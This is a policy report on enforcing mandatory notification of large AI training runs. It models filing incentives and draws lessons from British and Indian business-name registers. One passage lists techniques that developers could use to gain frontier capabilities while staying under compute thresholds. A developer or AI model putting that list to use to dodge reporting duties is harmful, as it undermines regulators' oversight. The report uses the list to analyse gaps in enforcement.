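# Enforcing mandatory disclosure of large AI training runs when developers gain nothing by disclosing

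## Why a developer may not report a training run

A training run is the computation, often lasting months, in which a developer uses data to set an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Some governments require developers to report their largest training runs, or to register as firms that carry them out, and others have considered doing so. The public gets most of any benefit from these reports. The developer has to do the paperwork and reveal information it would rather keep private, and it often gets nothing in return. It may therefore see no reason to report unless it expects someone to notice and punish a failure to do so.

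### How large a run is

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than 500,000 chip-weeks, or about 20,000 chips running at full speed for half a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting that much computation would cost about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments,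 at an hourly price they consider optimistic.

A developer can estimate the total computation for a training run before it starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has to do so anyway to plan its budget. There is less agreement on what the total should include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long run over the bulk of the data, because later adjustment of the model (fine-tuning) usually adds about 1 percent. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to make artificial training data. A developer near the reporting threshold could therefore conclude in good faith either that it must report or that it need not.

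The line is a compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value. The EU uses 10^25 FLOP. A US federal order used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and recent US state laws use the same figure to define a "frontier developer". Lawmakers chose computation because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. But Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk, and recommend it only as a first filter for deciding where officials should look more closely.

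### Registration, notification and licence

Registration puts a firm or a model on an official list without needing the state's approval. Notification means telling an authority about a particular event, such as a training run that will cross a threshold. A licence is permission, which the state may refuse. A developer could register once and notify the authority before each of two runs in a year without needing anyone's consent for either run.

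*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, separates thresholds above which a run is forbidden from thresholds above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Two of the proposals require oversight above 10^25 FLOP and ban runs above 10^27. A developer has more incentive to apply for a licence than to notify, because applying could get it permission to do something it wants to do, while notifying gets it only an acknowledgement.

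### What governments ask for and cannot see

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the requested information into four categories: notice before a frontier training run, details of physical security and cybersecurity, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. Notice comes first because officials cannot ask for the test results of a model they don't know exists.

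From outside a data centre, an inspector can see its size and power supply but not what the chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the existing regimes and found none with an independent technical way to check that developers had disclosed the relevant runs, or that the totals they reported were right. Heim and Koessler point out that compute providers, the companies that rent out large clusters of AI chips, can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model or the data. This check isn't available when a developer owns its chips.

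A missing report is also ambiguous, because the firm may have trained nothing large, arranged its work to stay below the training threshold, or broken the law. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model that already exists, and using far more computation when the model answers questions. Heim and Koessler think evasion is harder than this suggests, because with a given method, less training produces a weaker model. They are right when the method stays the same, but the four techniques change the method.

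### The filing inequality

Let b be the private benefit: what the developer itself gains by filing, apart from avoiding a penalty. Let c be the cost of filing, F the penalty for not filing, and p the probability that the authority imposes it. A developer that files ends up with b − c. A developer that stays silent loses pF on average, and this product is the expected penalty. Filing is the better choice when

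b + pF ≥ c.

In a hypothetical case with b = 0, filing costs $2 million, the fine F is $1 million, and the probability p of having to pay it is 0.8. The expected penalty pF is $800,000, which is less than the cost of filing, so the developer does not file. If the fine is instead $50,000 for each day the run goes unreported, and the developer would leave it unreported for 100 days, F rises to $5 million and pF to $4 million, so the developer files.

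A legislator can change the inequality in four ways. The first version of the example falls short by $1.2 million, and only some of these changes can close that gap on their own.

| Lever, with the rest unchanged | What it takes to make filing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Raise b, the private benefit | From zero to $1.2 million |
| Raise p, the probability of a penalty | Impossible: even certain punishment costs only $1 million |
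| Raise F, the penalty | From $1 million to $2.5 million |
| Lower c, the cost of filing | From $2 million to $800,000 |

The example assumes that developers that pay the fine never have to file. If the authority can also compel the filing, a silent developer avoids the $2 million cost of filing only if it isn't caught. Its expected loss is then 0.8 × ($1 million + $2 million) = $2.4 million, which is more than filing would cost, so even the flat fine is enough to make filing the better choice. This deterrent is weaker if the filing comes late. A notice due before a run reveals much less once the model is on sale, so filing late may cost the developer much less than filing on time.

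The paperwork is probably the smallest part of c, because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs and each does so once or twice a year. Secrecy matters more, because a notice can reveal when a developer's next model is coming and how big it will be. A notice also makes a developer's other duties easier to enforce. Under the EU's Act, the provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. These duties may bind the developer whether it files or not, but an authority will find them hard to enforce on a model it does not know about. Filing can also increase the risk from lawsuits, because it puts the amount of training computation on record, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat a large amount as a sign that harm was foreseeable. Every new duty that a legislature attaches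 to registration therefore makes silence more attractive, unless the expected penalty rises with it.

### Why sellers often disclose without a law

Economists have a well-known argument that firms will often disclose what they know without being required to. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist selling closed boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards. If a box has no label, the buyer concludes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three" to get a better price. A label promising at least six apples must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Whenever sellers with different numbers of apples make the same vague statement,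 the one with more gains by being exact, so every seller with any apples ends up revealing how many there are.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models this as a game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product and may reveal or withhold each one, but may not falsify any. The buyer then decides how much to buy. Milgrom shows that in any equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, including unexpected ones, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase, because the buyer takes anything he withholds to be bad news.

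Milgrom also applies the argument to a regulated firm facing a regulator, so it can hold when the recipient is an official. A firm seeking approval is in the salesman's position, because the official can withhold what it wants. A developer under a notification duty wants only to be left alone, so the official has no approval to withhold. The required information is also unfavorable to the developer, which would most like the authority to believe that it has no large run. Silence supports that belief.

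The argument also requires the recipient to know that something is missing. Grossman's buyer has the box in front of her. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He mentions but does not pursue a version in which she does not know how many facts the salesman holds. That version fits an official who cannot see whether a training run has taken place. If the official assumed the worst of every silent company, he would have to suspect thousands of firms that do no such training.

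Finally, Grossman states that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and he asks readers to treat his case against disclosure laws with "extreme caution" in that case. He also says such laws can raise the cost, because a seller who fears lawsuits over an omitted fact discloses an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and the reader has to search for what matters.

Milgrom's theory does help to explain what developers publish voluntarily. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, he finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. By the same logic, developers show customers flattering benchmark scores, and they may also show less flattering results to customers who know enough to ask for them.

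### Fear of punishment

If no buyer punishes silence, the expected penalty has to do the work. The standard account comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the gain from the offence, f for the punishment in money and U for the utility of money, and the expected utility is

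pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the expected payoff from breaking a rule is Y − pf, where Y is the gain from the violation, p is the chance of being caught and f is the penalty. A developer that doesn't file gains c − b, the cost of filing minus its benefit. It therefore stays silent when c − b is greater than pF, where F is the penalty for not filing, and files otherwise.

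Becker mainly studied how a state should choose p and f. Catching more offenders requires spending on police, courts and equipment, whereas a fine moves money from the offender to the public and costs society little beyond its collection. The cheapest policy against offenders who are indifferent to risk is therefore a small chance of a very large fine. In the invented example, a fine of $5 million at a probability of 0.8 and a fine of $400 million at a probability of 0.01 both have an expected penalty of $4 million. The larger fine is difficult to use in practice because a legislature has to enact it and a court has to impose it on a company for failing to send a form.

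Becker had some evidence that offenders respond in this way. He cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, based on US state data on seven serious crimes, which show that offences fell as either the probability of conviction or the punishment increased, and that the probability usually had the stronger effect. Those were crimes such as burglary and car theft, but *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* comes closer to a filing duty. It presented hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act. The managers reacted as strongly to the likelihood of a fine as to its size, as a firm would if it considered only the product pF. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than actual behaviour, and the study found that a firm's culture and its own past penalties also mattered.

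### Duty and reputation

The main rival to Becker's model starts from the observation that firms obey regulations more often than the threat of punishment can explain. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) lists the influences on compliance that earlier research had found: the likelihood of legal punishment, the risk of public backlash, and managers' own commitment to obeying the law.

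Four years earlier, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, had tested how much one firm's punishment affects other firms. They picked eight cases in which the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced a heavy penalty, and telephoned 233 firms in the same industries and states. Of the respondents, 89 percent could name some enforcement action, but only 42 percent recognised the case from their own industry when they heard it described. After hearing of such a case, 63 percent of the firms had done something about their own compliance. Thornton and colleagues thought most of the firms were already complying for other reasons, so they did not read the last figure as support for Becker. In their view, news of a penalty reminded firms to check their routines and reassured them that competitors who cut corners would be punished.

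Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls in the Second World War, had a rule of thumb that 20 percent of people will obey any regulation, 5 percent will try to evade it, and the other 75 percent will go along as long as the 5 percent get caught. This is an administrator's impression, not a measurement, but it gives enforcement a purpose that Becker's model leaves out, which is to keep the 75 percent complying. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers in electroplating and chemicals for *Motivating Management* (2005) and found that years of steady inspection mattered more than any single penalty, and that the threat of punishment worried small and medium firms far more than large ones.

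This evidence suggests that fines should influence frontier developers less, and reputation more, than Becker's model implies, because these developers are large and famous. However, nobody notices a missing notification the way neighbours notice a chemical cloud, so failing to file one would not hurt a developer's reputation. A sense of duty can make people comply even when nobody would find out, but the environmental managers were applying norms that most of the public shares and that their professions teach, and no such norms are established for reporting computation. The point about reassurance probably applies best to training runs, since the few frontier developers watch each other closely, and one that files while a rival stays silent and unpunished may not file again.

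Any public credit a developer earns by filing is part of b, and any loss of customers from being exposed as a non-filer adds to F. A firm that files simply because the law requires it will do so even when c is the larger side of the inequality, but a legislator cannot know in advance which developers are like that.

### Is the private benefit really zero?

Founders incorporate companies voluntarily because b, the benefit of registering, is large. People who trade together without incorporating are usually liable for the business's debts with everything they own. If they register a company with limited liability, they can lose only what they put in. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two founders have $1 million in private savings and think there is a one-in-ten chance the business will fail owing at least that much. Registration is then worth about $100,000 to them, and it requires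 only a modest fee and some forms. Officials don't have to search for founders who fail to incorporate, because founders get the benefit only by registering.

Nothing similar happens when a developer reports a training run, since the model works just as well if no official has heard of it. Still, a developer might get something for its trouble:

- an early answer from the authority about which duties apply, before the developer has spent the money;
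- credit with customers, insurers or government buyers who ask for proof of compliance;
- gentler treatment if the model later causes harm and investigators look at the firm's record;
- rules that bind its competitors as well.

Some evidence suggests that developers value the last of these benefits, the restraint on rivals. Pistillo and colleagues record that in 2023 OpenAI proposed a threshold based on capability or computation as a starting point for governing very powerful AI, and that Microsoft suggested a compute threshold might be the best option then available. But a developer benefits from restraint on its rivals whether or not it files its own report, so this benefit adds nothing to b. The other three benefits depend on the developer's own filing. Nobody seems to have estimated their size, and it is hard to believe that they regularly outweigh the exposure of secrets and the later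 duties. For most developers, b is probably small but above zero.

A government could also deliberately reward disclosure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the most advanced AI chips are in short supply, and suggests that governments could let companies assemble very large amounts of computing power only if they comply. A developer would then report its training runs to get chips, much as founders register their companies to protect their houses from business debts.

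## Registration of trading firms in Britain and India

Founders register a company to get limited liability, but a partnership in Victorian Britain, which lawyers called a firm, had no such reason to register. Two people could trade together under almost any name without telling the state. If the business failed, its creditors could pursue the partners personally, but only if they could find out who the partners were. Merchants who sold goods on credit spent more than fifty years asking Parliament for a public register of the people behind the names.

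### What the merchants wanted

In 1900 Alfred Emmott, the new member for Oldham, brought a registration bill before the House of Commons and recounted the history of the campaign in a speech printed in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The Associated Chambers of Commerce, which represented local business associations across the country, had taken up the question in 1862 and passed resolutions in favour almost every year since. In 1872 a select committee of the Commons took evidence on registration. Baring Brothers and several other banks supported it, as did Stubbs, a private agency that checked traders' credit. Thomas Farrer, the senior official at the Board of Trade, opposed it, as did two Manchester men, Edmund Potter and Robert Philips. Potter proposed a report against registration, but the committee rejected it by eight votes to three and decided that the law should compel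 firms to reveal their partners, except where people traded under their own full names.

Parliament did not act on this advice for decades. The chambers had a partnership bill drafted that included a register, but a committee removed the register in 1882. Members reintroduced it as a separate bill twelve times and never got a debate. Emmott's version covered only people who traded under names other than their own. John Smith did not have to register if he traded as John Smith, but he had to register his name and address if he traded as John Smith and Company. Smith and Jones had to do the same if they traded as Brown and Company.

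Supporters of the bill gave many examples of the harm done when firms concealed who owned them. Emmott had seen figures from one very large business which knew the partners' names in only a sixth of the private firms it dealt with. Another member, Monk, had a letter from a company in the north of England that traded with 4,000 firms and knew who owned about one in ten. It had supplied one merchant for many years and never learned that he had retired in favour of his son. Two years later the son was bankrupt and the company took a heavy loss. The War Office had struck a contractor off its list for fraud over coal, and he then sold it bad hay under another name. A factory inspector had to drop a case about unpainted walls because the magistrates' clerk wanted the occupiers' names and the inspector could not find them out.

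In each of these cases, a register entry would have benefited someone other than the firm that had to make it. Vicary Gibbs, a partner in a private firm, told the Commons that the bill would change nothing for a firm like his except that it would pay a small fee. Well-known London reference books already listed the partners, and the firm sent a circular to everyone it dealt with whenever one of them died. In the terms of the filing inequality, b was about zero and c was a few shillings. The chambers of commerce were still enthusiastic, because each of their members stood to benefit from thousands of other firms' entries.

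Merchants could in principle have asked their customers who they were, but Emmott said that an Englishman who met with searching questions took his business to a competitor. Lord Sumner, the bill's most formidable opponent, later conceded that a commercial traveller who demanded a shopkeeper's real name before taking his order would not get the order. This is a gap in the argument that sellers disclose without a law. Grossman's buyer assumes the worst of an unlabelled box of apples, but a wholesaler who assumed the worst of an unnamed firm lost the sale to a rival who didn't. Emmott thought the Americans had avoided this problem because firms there put their partners' names on the office door and the notepaper by custom, and when a credit agency reported that a firm had refused information, everyone took it as a bad mark. If he was right, withholding information hurt a firm in the United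 States but not in England, and the difference was not due to a registration statute.

### Penalties that only honest traders would fear

Emmott's bill would have fined an unregistered firm £1 a day. It would also have barred the firm from suing to enforce its contracts, a penalty this report calls a court disability. Most of the criticism in 1900 came from people who wanted a register but doubted that these penalties would produce a useful one.

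Stubbs, whose business would have gained as much as anyone's from registration, wrote that the honest trader would register willingly without a penalty, and that the fraudulent trader would "care nothing for the penalty of £1 per day". The agency gave the example of a swindler named Brown who calls himself William Jones and does not register. A supplier searches the register for William Jones, finds nothing, and reasonably concludes that the man is trading under his own name, since people who did so were exempt from registering. The supplier then trusts Brown more than he would have if there had been no register.

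Sixteen years later Rutherford, a Liverpool MP, proposed a remedy for this in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1916). He wanted every trader to register, including those who used their own names, as he said Germany and France already required. A name missing from the list would then be suspicious. He added that registering only one class would stigmatise reputable old houses that traded under a founder's name. Parliament did not adopt universal registration, which would have covered many traders with nothing to hide. A notification duty that applies only above a compute threshold has the same weakness as Emmott's bill.

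Gibbs raised a different objection, to the court disability. Losing the right to sue would not deter a firm that buys on credit without intending to pay, because it expects to be the defendant. Gibbs said such a firm would be glad to stay off the register, because creditors would have more trouble finding it. Only the fine could deter it, and he thought the fine should perhaps be heavier than the bill proposed.

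Emmott also considered the disability too weak on its own, because even honest firms would put off registering until they wanted to sue, leaving the register irregular and incomplete in the meantime. He held this view despite political pressure. In 1882 Joseph Chamberlain, then President of the Board of Trade, had accepted the principle of the bill on condition that its promoters drop the fine and rely on the disability.

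He gave a modest reply to the wider charge that the bill would miss the rogues. He said that Acts of Parliament cannot make people honest but can remove temptation, and that many weak men would refrain from fraud if detection looked easy. Stubbs and Gibbs had the stronger argument about professional swindlers. But a register of honest firms would still have been useful, because several of the losses that Emmott and Monk described involved no deception. The merchant's son who went bankrupt, for example, had hidden nothing, but nobody had told his supplier that the business had changed hands.

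The government supported the principle and wanted to know how much enforcement would cost and how many firms the bill would affect. A select committee examined the bill later in 1900. It agreed that public disclosure was desirable but found what it called grave departmental difficulties in the scheme, and the bill went no further.

### Lord Sumner's case against the register

The First World War revived the idea, because people suspected that German owners were trading behind English names. Lord Southwark, president of the London Chamber of Commerce, introduced a bill in the House of Lords in January 1916. Sumner, a judge, spoke against it, and the Lords rejected it (Hansard 1916). The Duke of Devonshire, for the government, offered little help and doubted that the register would have any practical value. Southwark tried again in March, and Sumner, knowing that he would probably lose this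 time, explained his reasons more fully (Hansard 1916).

Lord Sumner's first objection was about liberty. He said two men had a right to trade together without telling everybody, and some partners had respectable reasons for privacy, such as having retired and left their money in the business. Lord Muir-Mackenzie replied that this objection had almost lost its force, because the state already inspected, registered and valued people in every part of life. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Buckmaster, agreed with Sumner that a man should manage his own business, but said he should do so in his own name.

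Sumner also objected that the burden would fall on milliners, small shopkeepers and farmers in business with their sons, who would all have to file. He guessed that tens of thousands of people who paid their debts would go to this trouble so that wholesalers could avoid asking disagreeable questions. He argued that the courts already had a procedure for finding out who the partners were, which Parliament could improve, and that Parliament could also punish fraudulent partners directly. Buckmaster thought registration would be simple and cost practically nothing. Lord Loreburn pointed out that under the existing procedure, a trader had to sue before he could learn whom he had been dealing with.

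The part of Sumner's speech most relevant to later disclosure laws was about enforcement. The bill gave nobody the duty of making firms register or of prosecuting those that failed to. Without a busy new branch of a government department, Sumner said, a register that ought to hold 10,000 names would hold 400 or 500. A trader who was prosecuted would then tell the magistrates that vast numbers of other people had not registered and that nobody had ever troubled them. Southwark interrupted to ask whether that would be a defence. Sumner did not claim that it would be one in law, but asked the many peers who had sat as magistrates whether they would impose a serious penalty on a man who could truthfully say it. He was certain that they would impose a nominal one.

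Becker's model treats the probability and size of a penalty as things a legislator can set separately. On Sumner's account the size depends on the probability, because magistrates find it unfair to punish one offender heavily for something that everyone does. Suppose a fifth of defaulters face prosecution and pay £100 each, so the expected penalty is £20. If enforcement slackens and only a tenth face prosecution, the expected penalty falls to £10 under Becker's formula. If magistrates also halve the fine because default has become common, it falls to £5. The same reasoning counts against Becker's cheapest policy, a very small chance of a very large fine, because a court would hesitate to impose such a fine under a rarely enforced rule.

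Sumner also claimed that a register that falls behind is much worse than no register. He gave no reason, but Stubbs had given one in 1900. His story of Brown and William Jones illustrated how people rely on a list they believe to be complete.

None of the peers who replied said who would enforce the bill. Muir-Mackenzie had quoted a committee on the bankruptcy laws, which had been told that such a register would be hard to keep correct but had found no evidence of this. The Lords gave the bill its second reading and sent it to a select committee.

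### How the Commons strengthened the penalties

When the bill reached the Commons in October, E. G. Pretyman of the Board of Trade said openly that it could now pass because the war had removed the opposition to it. He had asked around the year before and learned that members would oppose it. The war had given the state a use for the information, though it had not made registration more rewarding for the firms that had to register.

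Pretyman thought the penalties were far too weak. Because the Lords select committee had worried about blackmail, a firm would owe the fine of £1 a day only after the Board of Trade had found it and told it to register. On those terms, he said, very few people would register until the Board required them to. Another member argued that a big business could decline to register, risk being caught, pay £1 a day if it was, and still be much better off. He called the fine "grotesquely insufficient" and wanted prison sentences as well.

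The government raised the fine to £5 a day and made it run from the date of the default. A member named King then proposed a ceiling of £50, which a firm would reach in ten days, to protect people who had overlooked some small change. According to Hansard, Pretyman refused because some firms stood to lose much more than £50 by registering, since they held contracts that they would never have won under their real names. He added that a firm that reached the ceiling would have no reason to register afterwards, because the fine could not grow.

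The 1872 committee had instead proposed a registration fee that rose rapidly with delay. This resembles a daily fine but gives a late firm nearly the opposite incentive, because the firm pays the late fee only if it comes forward, whereas a fine that runs until it registers gives it a reason to register soon. Suppose a firm expects to lose £2 by staying off the register, because it may one day need to sue for a small debt. Registering on time for five shillings is worth it. If the firm forgets, and the fee has climbed to £10 by the time it remembers, it does better to stay silent.

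Even the daily fine could frighten late filers, though, because the form asked for the date on which the business had begun. A firm that registered a year late would give the registrar evidence against itself, and each partner would owe £1,825 at the full rate. The Act contained no amnesty for firms that came forward voluntarily, so they had to trust the Board of Trade and the magistrates to be lenient.

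Members argued for longer about who could prosecute. The government wanted prosecutions in England to require the Board of Trade's consent, so that nobody could extort money from small traders who dreaded the police court. Sir George Cave, the Solicitor-General, remembered a man who had made a regular living by taking out summonses against company directors for trivial defaults and then charging them for copies of his very long affidavits. Opponents replied that officials could not search the whole country for defaulters, so information would have to come from private people, who would be put off by months of correspondence with a government department. One member predicted that the Act would go unenforced if consent were required. Cave promised to reconsider, and the section Parliament finally passed does not require consent.

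### The 1916 Act and its court disability

The Registration of Business Names Act became law at the end of 1916. *Secretarial practice*, a manual for company secretaries, reprints the text. Under section 7, if a firm failed to file without a reasonable excuse, magistrates could fine every partner up to £5 for each day of default, and they had to order the firm to file. Anyone who signed a statement they knew to be false could be imprisoned for three months, fined £20, or both.

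Under section 8, a firm that made a contract while in default could not go to court to enforce its rights under that contract, but the other party kept all of its own rights. In Hansard (1916), Harmood-Banner raised a colleague's worry about what this could mean for large dealings in cotton or corn. For example, an unregistered firm might agree to sell cotton for £10,000, and the market price might fall to £8,000 before delivery. A buyer who discovered that the firm had never registered could refuse the cotton and buy elsewhere, saving £2,000, and the firm could not sue. If the price rose to £12,000 instead, the buyer could still enforce the contract. A limited company that broke its own filing rules paid a fine but could still enforce its contracts. A small partnership could therefore lose far more than a large company for a similar lapse, and the money would go to the other party to the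 contract.

Cave accepted that the penalty was stringent but defended it as protection for anyone who contracts with an unregistered firm and may not know who the partners are, though the law entitles him to know. He relied on judges to prevent abuse, since a defaulter could ask the court for relief, which it could grant if the default was accidental or if relief was otherwise just and equitable. Cave said any court would grant relief if the other party had known of the default and kept quiet until it suited him to use it. The remaining conditions, which *Secretarial practice* also reprints, fit this defence. The defaulter normally paid the costs of the application. It could not get relief against a party who proved that he would never have made the contract had the firm registered. If the other party sued first, the defaulter could raise its own claims under the same contract in reply.

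| Proposal or law | Money penalty for not registering | Court disability |
|---|---|---|
| Select committee, 1872 | Registration fee that rises rapidly with delay | Yes |
| Emmott's bill, 1900 | £1 a day | Yes |
| Lords bill, October 1916 | £1 a day, once the Board of Trade has told the firm to register | Yes |
| British Act, 1916 | Up to £5 a day for each partner | Yes, unless a judge grants relief |
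| Indian Act, 1932 | None | Yes, and judges have no general power to grant relief |

### How many firms registered

Sumner expected nobody to enforce the Act, and the early record gives him some support. Hansard's *Business names registration* contains the reply to a member who asked the Board of Trade in the 1920s about prosecutions and compliance. From 1922 to 1926, the registry for England brought 96 cases and won convictions in 80 of them. Its busiest year was 1925, with 36 cases. Scotland had seven cases and seven convictions. These totals leave out prosecutions by the police and by private individuals.

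The minister also reported no general difficulty in getting information from people whom the registry knew to be under the duty, but this covers only firms that officials had already found. When asked what share of all the firms under the duty had registered, he said there was no data on which to base an estimate. The registry was cheap, costing £3,800 to run in England in the year to March 1927 and taking in £5,620 in fees.

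The only compliance figures date from when the government was trying to abolish the register, and each side cited numbers that supported its case. Lord Trefgarne, the minister who introduced the abolition bill, said that 35 to 40 percent of businesses did not comply (Hansard, 1981). He gave the example of a business that had registered once and never reported later changes. In the Commons, the trade minister Cecil Parkinson said that about 40 percent of inquiries at the registry failed because the business was either defunct or not listed (Hansard, 1981). A backbencher who supported him said the register held about 2.5 million names, at least a million of them out of date.

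These percentages measure different things, because a share of inquiries is not a share of firms. People probably look up a business more often when it has vanished or refused to pay, so the share of inquiries would make the register look worse than it was. John Smith, for the opposition, asked what scientific analysis lay behind the 40 percent, and Parkinson repeated the number in reply. The figures suggest that the register was large and badly out of date. Sumner had been wrong to expect a list of a few hundred names, but he was closer to the truth about its upkeep.

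Lord Ponsonby, who defended the register, told the Lords in a committee debate that compliance had risen from about 50 percent to 80 percent over the past few years (Hansard, 1981). He attributed the rise to banks, which had begun asking for a registration certificate before opening a business account. He gave the figures as his understanding and named no source, so they deserve some caution, but Lady Elliot, who had chaired the Consumer Council, described the same practice by banks. The legal penalties cannot explain the rise. Lord Lloyd, who wanted to keep the register and had written the chapter on business names in a standard legal encyclopedia, admitted that hundreds of defaulters had gone unpursued.

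If Ponsonby was right, the banks got firms to register within a few years, after fines of up to £5 a day had failed to do so for sixty. Firms now gained something by registering, because they needed a certificate to open an account. The banks also checked every customer, which no official did. But they checked only when the account was opened, so a business that later changed hands had no more reason than before to tell the registrar. That fits Trefgarne's description of defaulters who had registered and then let their entries go out of date.

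### Why Britain closed the register

The government announced in April 1980 that it could no longer justify a central register, and described the decision as part of a policy of cutting non-essential functions (Hansard, 1980). Abolition would save about £750,000 a year and some 70 civil service posts, according to the rough breakdown Parkinson gave the Commons.

The decision rested on doubts about enforcement as well as on money. Parkinson accepted that the register would pay for itself if the registration fee rose from £1 to £5 and a smaller fee from 25p to £1. Shell, the Birmingham chamber of commerce and others were asking the government to raise the fees and keep the service. He replied that higher fees would make the system financially viable but that it still would not work, because nobody could enforce a nationwide register of this kind. He strongly suspected that the businesses that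 did not bother to register were the ones committing fraud, as Stubbs had predicted. He also said that the register gave "a spurious certainty"; Sumner had made the same point about neglected registers.

Trefgarne explained why businesses neglected to register their names. He said an effective system would need new legislation, many more staff and much higher charges on small businesses, a high proportion of which "would see no advantage whatsoever". Registration did not give a business limited liability, as forming a company did, or even an exclusive right to its name.

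The people who used the register, nearly all of them to look up somebody else, fought hard for it. Ponsonby told of a woman who had paid a £100 deposit to have her sofa and chairs re-covered. When she came back, the shopkeeper claimed that the business had changed hands and that he had no record of her money. A consumer advice centre found from the register that he had owned the shop all along, and she got her furniture back with the deposit taken off the bill. Consumer groups, chambers of commerce, banks and solicitors all wanted to keep such a service. They could point out that nobody had seriously tried to improve it. A committee on company law had recommended in 1962 that businesses renew their entries every year, and a 1978 bill would have built the register up, but nothing came of either.

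The UK Parliament's *Companies Act 1981* (1981), passed on 30 October of that year, abolished the register. In one of the last debates, recorded in Hansard, Smith said that the government had hoped to sell the records but found no buyers. The paper was to be recycled in April 1982.

The duty to disclose survived in another form. A business under an assumed name now had to print its owners' names on its letters and demands for payment, display them on its premises, and give them to anyone it dealt with who asked. Members had suggested much the same thing in 1916. This duty helps less with a trader who has disappeared, and a dishonest one can print a false name. But a customer can see when a letter lacks an owner's name, and nobody has to maintain a central list. The duty works because the people who need a trader's name are those who deal with him. It would do little for an official who needs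 to know about a training run before there are any customers.

### India's voluntary register

The special committee that prepared the Indian Partnership Act of 1932 considered the British Act of 1916 but rejected compulsory registration with a fine as "too drastic" for a beginning in India. It made registration voluntary and kept the court disability as the reason to register. This avoided the question of whether small and short-lived ventures would have to register, which the committee expected to cause trouble. The same question had come up in Britain, where Emmott complained in 1900 that opponents had held up his bill for years by asking whether two street sellers who bought a donkey together for a temporary purpose would have to register.

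Under Section 69 of the Act, a firm cannot sue an outsider to enforce a contractual right unless the firm is registered and the partners who are suing are listed on the register. A partner in an unregistered firm also cannot sue the firm or the other partners on their contract, though he may sue to dissolve the firm or settle its accounts. Minor claims are exempt. The section is harsher than the British one in some respects. It stops an unregistered firm from setting off its own contract claim when someone sues it, and it gives judges no general power to excuse an innocent mistake.

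It is also gentler, because section 69 requires a firm to be registered only when it files the suit, whereas the British Act required registration by the time the firm made the contract. An Indian firm can therefore trade for years without registering and then register when a customer refuses to pay. Emmott had predicted that firms would do this if the disability were the only penalty. The rule gives people no information about an unregistered firm when they are deciding whether to trust it. A penalty of the Indian type would do very little to enforce a duty to give notice before a training run, because the developer could wait to give notice until it had a reason to go to court.

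Firms that don't know the rule, or forget it, can lose money that customers owe them. Suppose an unregistered firm sells cloth on credit and the buyer does not pay. The firm sues, the buyer cites section 69, and the court dismisses the case without considering whether he owes the money. Registering during the case does not save it. The firm has to register and sue again, normally within three years of the date the debt fell due. After that, the debt is still valid but the firm can't recover it in court, so the buyer may keep the cloth without paying.

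India's Supreme Court has narrowed the bar on lawsuits by unregistered firms. In *Haldiram Bhujiawala v. Anand Kumar Deepak Kumar* (2000), the owners of a snack-food brand sued to stop a rival from using the name, and the rival objected that their firm was unregistered. The Court let the suit go ahead. It held that Section 69 bars claims under contracts that the firm made with the defendant in the course of business, but not claims based on a statute or the general law, such as the right to stop someone passing off his goods as yours. An unregistered firm can therefore sue an outsider to protect its brand, but it still cannot sue a customer to collect a debt.

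In *Sunkari Tirumala Rao v. Penki Aruna Kumari* (2025), the Court applied the rule to members of an unregistered partnership who had sued another partner to recover money. It held that section 69 barred the suit, and said that they should have asked for the firm's dissolution and a settlement of its accounts. The defendant avoided the claim, at least in that form, without any court deciding whether the money was due.

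British law now has a narrower rule for businesses that fail to disclose their owners' names. A court dismisses the business's claim only if the other side shows that the failure cost it money or prevented it from pursuing a claim of its own, and even then the judge may let the case continue. This rule returns to Cave's justification, that the law was protecting people who did not know whom they were dealing with. That justification would be hard to extend to AI. A customer who pays for access to a model knows which company is selling it, whether or not the company reported the training run. Barring the company from suing would therefore let a customer who had not been misled avoid paying its bill.

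## Registration of clinical trials

Medicine offers a clearer comparison of rewards and penalties than the British banks' certificates did, because many of the same companies and researchers have faced both. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials, which test treatments on people, unless they were on a public register from the start. Since 2007, a US statute has also required disclosure of the results of many trials, and it allows daily fines for withholding them.

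### What a sponsor gains and loses

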